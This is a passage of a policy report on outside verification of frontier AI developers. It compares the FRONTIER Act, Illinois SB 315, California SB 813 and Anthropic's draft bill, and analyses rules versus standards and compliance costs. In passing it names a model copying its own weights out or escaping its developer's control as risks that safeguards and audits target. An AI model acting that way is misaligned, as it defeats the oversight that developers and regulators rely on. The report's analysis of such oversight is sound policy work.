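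If a framework requires two employees to approve every copy of a model's weights, the auditor can check the approvals against the access logs. An independent verification organization (IVO) would have to judge whether two approvals are enough to stop, for example, a thief who bribes both employees or a model that tries to copy itself out. A company that follows a weak framework could pass the audit every year. The bill limits this problem by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them annually.

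Illinois has enacted only the compliance audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire independent auditors from 1 January 2028. The auditors will report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis that covers several states' bills, the report must also describe material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The requirements it lists do not include an opinion on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

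A compliance audit is still useful because it could expose a safety committee that never meets or tests that never took place, using evidence that an ordinary auditor can understand. Illinois also requires developers to publish a redacted version of the report, so outsiders can see which promises a company broke.

### Who could still be sued

The FRONTIER Act would give developers no protection from lawsuits, even if an IVO had approved everything they did. It preserves state laws that apply generally and don't target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law. A favourable assessment would be evidence of care, but an unfavourable one could be very damaging in court, because it would show that the developer knew of a weakness and perhaps that it had rejected a specific fix.

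The bill does give a licensed IVO immunity from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception covers deaths and serious physical injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The owner of a power grid destroyed in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO for the damage even if the IVO had knowingly falsified its report. The bill forbids false reports but sets no fine for an IVO that writes one, so the main sanction would be the loss of its licence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not mention the immunity.

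The practical argument for giving verifiers immunity is that few people would enter the business without it. A small firm of specialists could never pay for a disaster that cost billions, and might not find an insurer willing to cover the risk. But immunity also removes one of the ordinary reasons for a verifier to be careful.

### How California's SB 813 lost its liability protection

California's SB 813 began as something close to Ball's proposal. Fathom sponsored the bill, which called its private certifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. The law firm Pillsbury describes the protection as an affirmative defence that failed only if the harm came from intentional misconduct, and on that reading even a reckless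 developer would have kept it.

By May 2025 the protection had been narrowed to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had used reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, amended it again on 5 January 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes that version as creating a state commission and independent verification organisations (IVOs). The protection had been removed by June 2026, and probably by January. The reason for removing it is unconfirmed.

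Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has no commission. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs), considering their expertise, staff and independence. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO can accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

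If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Assembly committee added this clause in July, when the planned commission was still going to publish safety standards for AI systems. The final act mainly has the agency set criteria for auditors, so it is unclear which standards would count. Even if the clause applies, it only repeats how courts usually treat evidence that a company followed an accepted practice.

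The act therefore gives a developer little legal reason to hire an IVO. A clean audit might help the developer in court, but a critical one could help the other side. Customers or insurers might still ask for an audit, and an official list of qualified auditors would be useful if California later made audits compulsory. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the act the first such law in the country.

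### The revised FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had not passed by December 2026, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Trahan's party won control of both chambers in November, so she will probably be in a stronger position next year.

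Her new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only less stringent state laws. The July text bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets.

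The revision would in effect create an equivalence test between laws. Illinois requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whatever they spend. The July text requires a compliance audit of companies with at least $50 million in revenue over three years, but only if they have also spent $1 billion on AI. Each rule covers some companies that the other does not, so a court might struggle to decide which is less stringent.

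Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private text. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each covered developer and its models and have to report imminent dangers within 72 hours. To halt a model, the government would have to ask a federal judge in Washington and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

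That is narrower than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes. He wrote that the government should block or reverse a release if a model does not meet high safety standards. The policy framework Anthropic published with the essay has evaluators review the developer's own risk report and state publicly whether they disagree with its key claims. An evaluator could do that without deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, which makes the task more manageable than an IVO's.

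| Scheme | What the outside body judges | Must developers take part? | Protection for developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Compliance with the private body's technical standards | No | From tort suits over customers' misuse | Proposed in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Yes, if very large | None | Pending, with a revision under way |
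| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | None | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Risks, by the IVO's own methods | No | None, but an audit can be evidence | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer and its models | Yes, for the largest | Unconfirmed | Private draft |

### Whether competition would produce strict verifiers

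The best argument for licensed verifiers is that they can change their methods without new legislation. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute. If a benchmark stopped being useful, a verifier could replace it within weeks. A private firm can also probably pay its staff more than a government agency can, and King expects former AI company engineers and people from the insurance industry to set up verifiers.

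Ball adds that several competing bodies could try different methods and specialise, for example in open-weight models. That would help while nobody knows the best way to assess a frontier model, as long as somebody can tell which methods work.

The most serious objection is that developers would choose their own verifier. King writes that no developer would want an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, or one that charged more. But a developer might also avoid one with a reputation for finding problems. New Zealand's private building certifiers faced the same pressure. The FRONTIER Act does not itself limit how often a developer can change its IVO. It also lacks Ball's deterrent, because a developer has no legal protection to lose if its IVO's licence is revoked.

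The small number of customers makes this worse. If six companies were large enough to need an IVO and three IVOs shared the work equally, each IVO would lose half its income from these assessments when one client left. The bill includes some safeguards. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, and Congress's auditors would report every year on the verifiers' independence.

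King also expects each verifier's record to encourage good work. Records can do this for building inspectors or accountants, whose mistakes come to light fairly often, but even a lax IVO may go years without a catastrophe among its clients. Suppose the clients of a lax IVO have a combined 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and those of a strict one 0.5 per cent. After five years the lax IVO still has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, and the strict one about 98 per cent. Developers and officials would need to look at smaller incidents and repeat some assessments to tell them apart.

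The market for AI auditing also barely exists yet. In a letter opposing an earlier California bill, four business groups, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that auditors had no common standards or professional rules. The groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but the complaint was reasonable. The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by starting the assessment duty no earlier than a year after the first IVO with capacity is licensed, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified.

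The independence requirement could make the shortage worse, because the best-qualified people may own shares in AI companies. Ball suggests making them sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards of private regulators, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. Each rule would make a verifier more independent but leave it fewer people to hire.

Finally, licensing private bodies doesn't make a vague goal clearer. In the epidemic example, one IVO passed the model and the other failed it because the law left the hardest estimate to them. A developer could simply hire the IVO that would pass its model. Fathom describes the FRONTIER Act as setting "one public standard", but without detailed rules from the Under Secretary, each IVO would in practice have its own standard.

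### Standards and checks run by government

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favours an alternative in which a regulator sets the standards and government leads in checking that developers meet them. Amodei's essay also took a government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, as a model, but he wanted qualified third parties to do the testing.

Under this approach, a developer could not shop around for a lenient reading of the law, and an official who found a problem would not lose a client. All developers would face the same published standards. A regulator could decide how to value lives and benefits, or replace the benefit-risk test with one that is easier to check. In the epidemic example, the two assessors would have to use the same method, but they might still disagree about the probability.

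Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. California's Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection to the seven-person commission in the earlier version of SB 813, saying its members could not have the expertise to evaluate standards for every use of AI. That objection is weaker for a regulator that covers only a handful of frontier developers and can hire staff. The government would still need many of the same experts under the FRONTIER Act, because officials would have to decide whether every element of an IVO's plan was adequate.

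The two approaches can also be combined. King wants Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that already develops tests for advanced models, so it can supply methods for government and industry to share. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have given the centre $100 million a year and put it in charge of licensing IVOs. If every IVO had to run the same core tests, their results would be easier to compare, and each could still add its own.

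The government could also assign a verifier to each developer and pay for the work from a common fund. Anthropic's June framework suggests pooled or government funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on the companies they review. An IVO could then give a developer a bad report without risking its own income. The FRONTIER Act's July text, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 all let the developer hire its own verifier.

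## What each approach costs developers, courts and regulators

Licensed verifiers charge for their judgment, and so do the lawyers and expert witnesses who do similar work in court. A list moves much of this expense to the drafting stage. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argued that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often people will use the law.

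### How many decisions repay the cost of a list

Let *P* be the cost of drafting the law and *a* the cost of each decision under it. A list becomes cheaper than a legal standard once the number of decisions exceeds

(*P* list − *P* standard) / (*a* standard − *a* list)

In an example with invented figures, a list of measures for guarding model weights costs $6 million to write, because the drafters have to study attacks and agree on defences. A duty to take reasonable care costs $1 million to write. Each decision then costs the developer, the regulator and the court a combined $0.2 million under the list and $0.7 million under the duty. The list costs $5 million more to write but saves $0.5 million per decision, so the total costs are equal after 10 decisions. If the legislature has to write the list three times, at $6 million each time, they are equal after 34.

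| Decisions | List written once | List written three times | Legal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $7.0 million | $19.0 million | $4.5 million |
| 10 | $8.0 million | $20.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 34 | $12.8 million | $24.8 million | $24.8 million |
| 50 | $16.0 million | $28.0 million | $36.0 million |

Each complete rewrite of the list adds $6 million, which takes another 12 decisions to recover. A list that needs rewriting every year therefore needs 12 decisions a year to cover its upkeep, or four if each revision costs only $2 million. A list of capability tests would probably need far more rewriting than a requirement to log access.

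Draft C, which lists five measures but accepts substitutes, costs as much to write as a list without substitutes, but someone must also judge the substitutes. Allowing them adds little cost if most companies follow the list. If one decision in five involves a substitute, and each of those costs $0.7 million, the average decision costs $0.3 million and Draft C becomes cheaper overall than the legal standard at the 13th decision. If four in five involve a substitute, as might happen with a list as incomplete as New Zealand's was for exterior walls, the average rises to $0.6 million and Draft C breaks even after 50 decisions.

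Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. "Encrypt the weights" is a simple rule, while a 40-page table of acceptable encryption for each kind of server is a complicated one. A legislature that finds a list too crude could therefore add detail instead of switching to an open-ended test, although both drafting and compliance would cost more.

### What counts as a decision

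The formula is harder to use for frontier AI because the law would cover only a few developers, and each may release several models a year.

Suppose six developers are large enough to need an independent verification organisation (IVO) under the FRONTIER Act. Each would be assessed every six months, making 12 decisions a year, so a list written once would break even within the first year. If each developer released five models a year and every release needed a separate decision, there would be 30 decisions a year. But if only court judgments counted and there was one a year, the list would take ten years to break even, and much of it would probably be out of date by then.

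Court judgments alone are too narrow a measure of how often a rule is used, because Kaplow's argument also covers people working out what the law requires before they act. A developer's security team may have to do this whenever it opens a data centre or hires a new supplier, even if no case reaches court, so people can use a rule against a rare disaster every week. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

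Counting every release may exaggerate the savings from a list, because a regulator that has spent months understanding one developer's security won't have to start again for the next model. Suppose the first decision on each of the six developers costs $0.7 million under the legal standard, but later ones cost only $0.3 million. The list then saves $3 million on those six decisions and $0.1 million on each later one, so it breaks even at 26 decisions instead of 10. This assumes that the new models resemble the old ones. If a developer moved from chatbots to agents that run code for days, much of the earlier work would be of little use.

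### Colin Diver's pilots

A list can be easy to apply and still be a bad rule. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver judged a rule by three qualities. It is transparent if its audience understands its words the same way, accessible if people can apply it without too much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted.

His main example was the American rule that made airline pilots retire at 60. The aim, as he framed it, was for pilots to stop when the risk of accidents outweighed the cost of training a replacement. He compared three ways of writing that down:

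- No one may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60. Everybody understands this, but it grounds some safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones in the air.
- No one may fly who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident. This sounds closer to the aim, but doctors and inspectors would disagree about who qualifies.
- No one may fly who falls into certain categories in a set of tables covering age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on. The tables might pick out the right pilots, but they would be a nuisance to use.

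Adding an exception to the age limit doesn't solve the problem. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots is vague, while one for pilots who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. The alternative clauses in AI statutes have the same difficulty. Colorado's "substantially equivalent" clause was vague, while a clause that admitted any certified framework would be clear but might let in a poor one. Diver also doubted that it helps much to list the factors a decision-maker should consider without defining or weighting them.

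He suggested measuring the three qualities by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the rule's audience. The share of people who agree with each other indicates transparency, the time they take indicates accessibility, and the share who give the answer the rulemaker wanted indicates congruence. A legislature could test an AI bill this way before passing it, for example by showing 20 security engineers descriptions of ten networked systems and asking which satisfy Draft B. The test would cost very little compared with a lawsuit, but it would show only what the engineers thought the words meant, not whether the systems were secure.

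Diver thought the right degree of precision varied from rule to rule. Clear rules suit harmful conduct that is easy to hide, such as careless transport of dangerous chemicals. They also suit agencies with many cases. Of four he had studied, the mine safety agency had the most cases and the clearest penalty rules. Flexible or very detailed rules make more sense when a wrong classification does a lot of damage. He expected licensing standards to be vaguer than prohibitions, because officials use them to predict future conduct. He also expected large groups of lawmakers to prefer vague wording, since it leaves them less to agree on.

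In frontier AI, poor security inside a data centre is easy to hide, which favours a precise rule, but the decisions are few and a mistake could be disastrous, which favours flexibility. The FRONTIER Act requires every element of an IVO's plan to be "adequate" before the IVO can be licensed. This fits his prediction about licences, and it meant the members of Congress who drafted the Act didn't have to agree on what an adequate test is.

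### What developers pay

No reliable public figure exists for what a frontier developer spends to comply with an AI safety law, or for how much more it costs to argue equivalence than to follow a list. The best actual prices come from medical devices. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists these application fees for the year starting October 2026.

| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
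|---|---|---|
| 510(k), equivalence to an older device | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo, for the first device of its kind | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |

The FDA's fee for full approval is about 22 times its fee for an equivalence review, known as a 510(k). Congress set the 510(k) fee as a percentage of the full fee, so the ratio doesn't measure the difference in work. A company can avoid the FDA's 510(k) fee by using an accredited outside reviewer, but it then has to pay the reviewer.

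In the middle row, the company with the first device of its kind pays nearly seven times the 510(k) fee, and its rivals can then use that device as their comparator. An AI developer that proved a new safeguard acceptable might likewise end up paying for work that benefits its competitors. A regulator could reduce this problem by charging later users a share of the cost, but only if it could tell who had relied on the first decision.

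Fees are a small part of the total cost. Sertkaya, Jessup and DeVries (2019) estimated that developing a complex device for full approval costs $526.4 million, including failed attempts and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. That figure comes from a model, not from companies' accounts. A Stanford team under Josh Makower surveyed more than 200 companies for *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), which was sponsored by trade groups for device makers and venture capitalists. According to MedCity News, the survey found a much lower average of $94 million for a high-risk device with full approval, and $31 million for a 510(k) device. Of that $31 million, $24 million went on activities that depended on or related to the FDA.

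The survey's sponsors wanted a lighter process, so its averages are best read as an interested party's estimate. A careful company would also have done some of the testing included in the $24 million even if no regulator had required it. The $63 million gap between the averages doesn't show what one company would save by using the equivalence route, because the two groups contained different devices. Even if the true average were a tenth of the $24 million, the current 510(k) fee would be about 1 per cent of it.

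For AI, the documents and audits probably cost more than any filing fee. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits by firms with proven expertise in frontier-model safety, according to the National Law Review, but no price for such an audit appears to be public. King compares checking that a company followed its own framework to skimming a student's essay for completeness, and he compares judging the framework itself to grading the essay's arguments. This suggests that an IVO's assessment would cost much more than an audit, but he gives no figure for either.

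Delay could cost a developer more than both. If a new model would bring in $100 million a month, a one-month delay would defer revenue equal to about 157 times the FDA's full-approval fee. The EU code's "similarly safe or safer" rule can save about a month, so it may be worth a great deal to a developer.

### Small entrants and open-weight developers

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, but revenue is a poor guide to what an AI company can afford. Suppose an audit costs $1 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million, the threshold in Illinois. It is 6 per cent for a company that only just counts as "large" under the FRONTIER Act, with $50 million in revenue over three years. But that company must also have spent $1 billion on AI in the same period, and three years of audits would add only 0.3 per cent to that.

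The FRONTIER Act's threshold for an IVO assessment has the opposite fault. King points out that a venture could spend well over $10 billion on development and still escape assessment because it has little or no revenue. He wants either revenue or spending to be enough to trigger the requirement. Some companies with few customers would then have to pay for an assessment, but any company that has spent $10 billion on AI can probably afford one.

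The FDA charges small businesses a quarter of the normal fee. In its next five-year programme, it plans to lower submission fees and offer reductions and waivers to qualifying American small businesses. Similar discounts for AI companies would reduce filing costs but not the cost of producing the evidence. A list of safe harbours probably helps small developers most, because a few engineers can follow it without hiring an expert in proving equivalence.

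Small developers also gain less from some equivalence tests than new device companies do. A new device company can compare its product with a competitor's, but under the EU code, a developer usually has to use one of its own models as the reference. An established developer can therefore use last year's flagship to shorten the assessment of a cheaper version, while a new developer has no reference model and must do the full assessment.

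Developers of open-weight models can't carry out some of the listed measures, such as capping copying or logging every access, so Draft A would in effect ban them from publishing their weights unless the legislature made an exception. An equivalence test could let them argue that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, but not if the model was compared with a service whose operator can watch for misuse and block customers. Nobody seems to have estimated what either approach would cost these developers.

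### What governments expect to spend

Most of the public cost figures for American AI laws are forecasts that officials made while legislators were considering a bill or a budget, and none of the figures below measures actual spending. The Texas figures come from the Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025). The California figures come from a California Legislature analysis and from Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*, an article about the state Department of Justice's budget request. Colorado's legislative staff also published several fiscal notes.

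| Law | Expected cost | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | $24.9 million over two years, then $10.2 million a year, with 20 new staff | Legislature's budget staff |
| California SB 53, state Department of Justice only | "Low millions" of dollars a year | Legislative analysts |
| California SB 53, state Department of Justice only | $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funding | The department's request |
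| Colorado SB 24-205, courts only | $673,957 and 7.6 staff in the first year | Judicial Department |
| Colorado SB 26-189, as introduced | $120,596 and 0.8 staff in the first year, then nothing | Legislative staff |

The Texas note is the most detailed. Of the $10.2 million a year, $4 million would pay for AI experts to advise the attorney general and testify in court. That is more than three times the salaries of the 12 staff the attorney general asked for, and equals the maximum penalties for 20 violations that a company can't cure, at $200,000 each. An easily checked list would reduce the need for experts, but the Texas safe harbour depends on whether a company "substantially" followed a very general framework, and many of the act's other questions are about intent.

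Running the sandbox, in which companies test systems under state supervision, would cost another $3 million. The Legislative Budget Board put the cost at between $50,000 and $400,000 for each AI system, one of the few official estimates of what a government spends to deal with a single system. According to its note, no agency has to carry out the act unless legislators fund it.

Industry Insider reports that California's justice department expected to spend about $250,000 a year on consultants, one-sixteenth of the Texas budget for experts. SB 53 applies to far fewer companies and raises the narrower question of whether a developer followed its own framework. But the saving may not last, because California's suit against OpenAI rests on broader claims that may need a lot of expert evidence.

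Colorado's figures show how much the cost can depend on a definition. In estimating their costs, the courts assumed that the act covered any work a computer completed without a human, but the legislature's staff thought the definition of an AI system was narrower (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Agencies still disagreed about which systems the act covered when a later note was published (Colorado General Assembly, 2025). The courts had asked for seven staff, mainly with software that gives people on probation a risk score in mind, but legislators funded half a post. The local television station Denver7 reported that the courts then raised their estimate from about $700,000 to at least $1.4 million.

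The replacement law looks much cheaper. The Colorado General Assembly (2026) estimated that the introduced version would cost $120,596, and a later note from the Assembly, apparently on the same bill, reduced that to $56,286 and 0.4 staff. These figures aren't directly comparable with the courts' estimate, because the money is mostly for the state's Department of Law. Much of the saving also came from asking companies to do less, since the legislature had removed the risk-management programmes.

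Little staffing data is available for the bodies that would judge equivalence. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on research, policy and support for industry. The number who assess safety reports from frontier developers is unconfirmed. No reliable current staffing figure is available for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act proposed a budget of $100 million a year, but the bill as introduced did not include it.

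The FDA's device fees give an idea of the scale of an agency that makes equivalence judgments every day. Its base target for the year from October 2026 is about $418 million, up 14 per cent, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The fees also fund full approvals and other work, so the cost of each equivalence decision can't be worked out from this figure. An AI regulator overseeing six large developers could also charge fees to keep the cost off taxpayers, but it would depend on very few payers and would have to set the fees so that it lost nothing by rejecting an application.

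Keeping a list current also costs money, but there is no published figure for AI. Companies usually pay the experts who sit on technical committees, so public budgets leave out much of the expense. Legislators can make updates cheaper by delegating them to an official, provided they give the official enough power. King notes that under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

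### Court time and expert witnesses

Court time costs much less than the parties' evidence, at least in cases about AI. California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses puts the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500, so a ten-day trial would cost the court about $105,000. The $4 million that Texas expects to need for experts each year would pay for about 380 court days.

The court-day figure comes from an analysis of SB 813. Legislative staff warned that the bill's rebuttable presumption might prompt lawsuits that wouldn't otherwise be filed, and might make cases more complex. The added complexity is more plausible, because the parties could have spent days arguing about whether the certificate was valid and whether the plaintiff had overcome the presumption. It's hard to see why a presumption that protected certified developers would attract plaintiffs. The staff called the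 total cost to the courts unknown. The warning may already have been out of date by the time of the January 2026 analysis, since the bill had probably lost the presumption.

An immunity with clear conditions, such as Michigan's for approved drugs, should save the most court time, because a judge can dismiss the case before the parties hire experts. An affirmative defence such as Ohio's saves less time. Under an equivalence test, the parties may need experts on the comparator as well as on the developer's system.

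Nobody has compiled an average time to a decision, and the times vary too much for one to be useful. NHTSA took 11 months to approve the Zoox robotaxi, while the Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash. These times aren't directly comparable, because NHTSA was predicting safety and the jury was assigning blame. No court has yet decided a case on an AI safe harbour, so nobody knows whether these clauses shorten lawsuits.

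A developer that operates in several states also faces the risk that their courts will rule differently on the same safeguard. Suppose each of five courts has a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. If the courts decide independently, the chance that all five accept it is 59 per cent. A company with one set of servers can't easily follow a different security plan for each state, so it may have to satisfy the strictest court. In practice, judges read each other's decisions, which should narrow the differences unless most cases settle.

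A published equivalence decision, like the FAA's memoranda, helps other companies because they can see the reasoning. A private advisory opinion or a confidential report to the EU's AI Office helps mainly the company involved. Publishing more of these decisions would reduce the work needed for later ones, although regulators would have to leave out details that could help a thief.

### What the public pays when the law is wrong

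Diver distinguished two kinds of error. Officials may misunderstand a vague rule when they apply it, and the drafters of a precise rule may have described the wrong conduct. Making a rule more precise tends to reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. Either error can leave people less safe, and neither appears in a fiscal note.

A list does harm when it protects a company that has left a dangerous gap in its precautions. In the invented example, a list used 12 times a year saves $6 million a year in decision costs. If the list also leads developers to neglect a precaution, and this adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a stolen model causes $10 billion in damage, the public's expected loss is $10 million a year, which exceeds the savings. If the added chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year and the list is still worth having. A legislature could not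 determine from existing data which figure is closer to the truth.

A vague equivalence test can also discourage improvements. A developer that wants to replace a listed control with a better one may decide that the improvement isn't worth the legal fees or the risk of failing the test. It then keeps the slightly less effective control, and nobody outside the company learns that a safer one was available, so this harm is probably the hardest to measure. Uncertainty can also lead developers to spend more than the law requires, and some of that extra spending may provide real protection.

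The best attempts to count the full costs come from older fields, and even those are open to dispute. Estimates of the cost of New Zealand's leaky buildings differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on which houses the estimators count and which benefits they subtract. Texas could calculate how much it didn't spend on services when its schools limited special education, but not how much the children lost by going without them.

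These errors limit the questions about AI that Kaplow's formula can settle. It works well for matters such as the format of an incident report, where a mistake is easy to fix and the main question is how much time people spend on the report. For the security of a frontier model's weights, a few million dollars in drafting or legal costs could matter much less than a small change in the chance of a theft.
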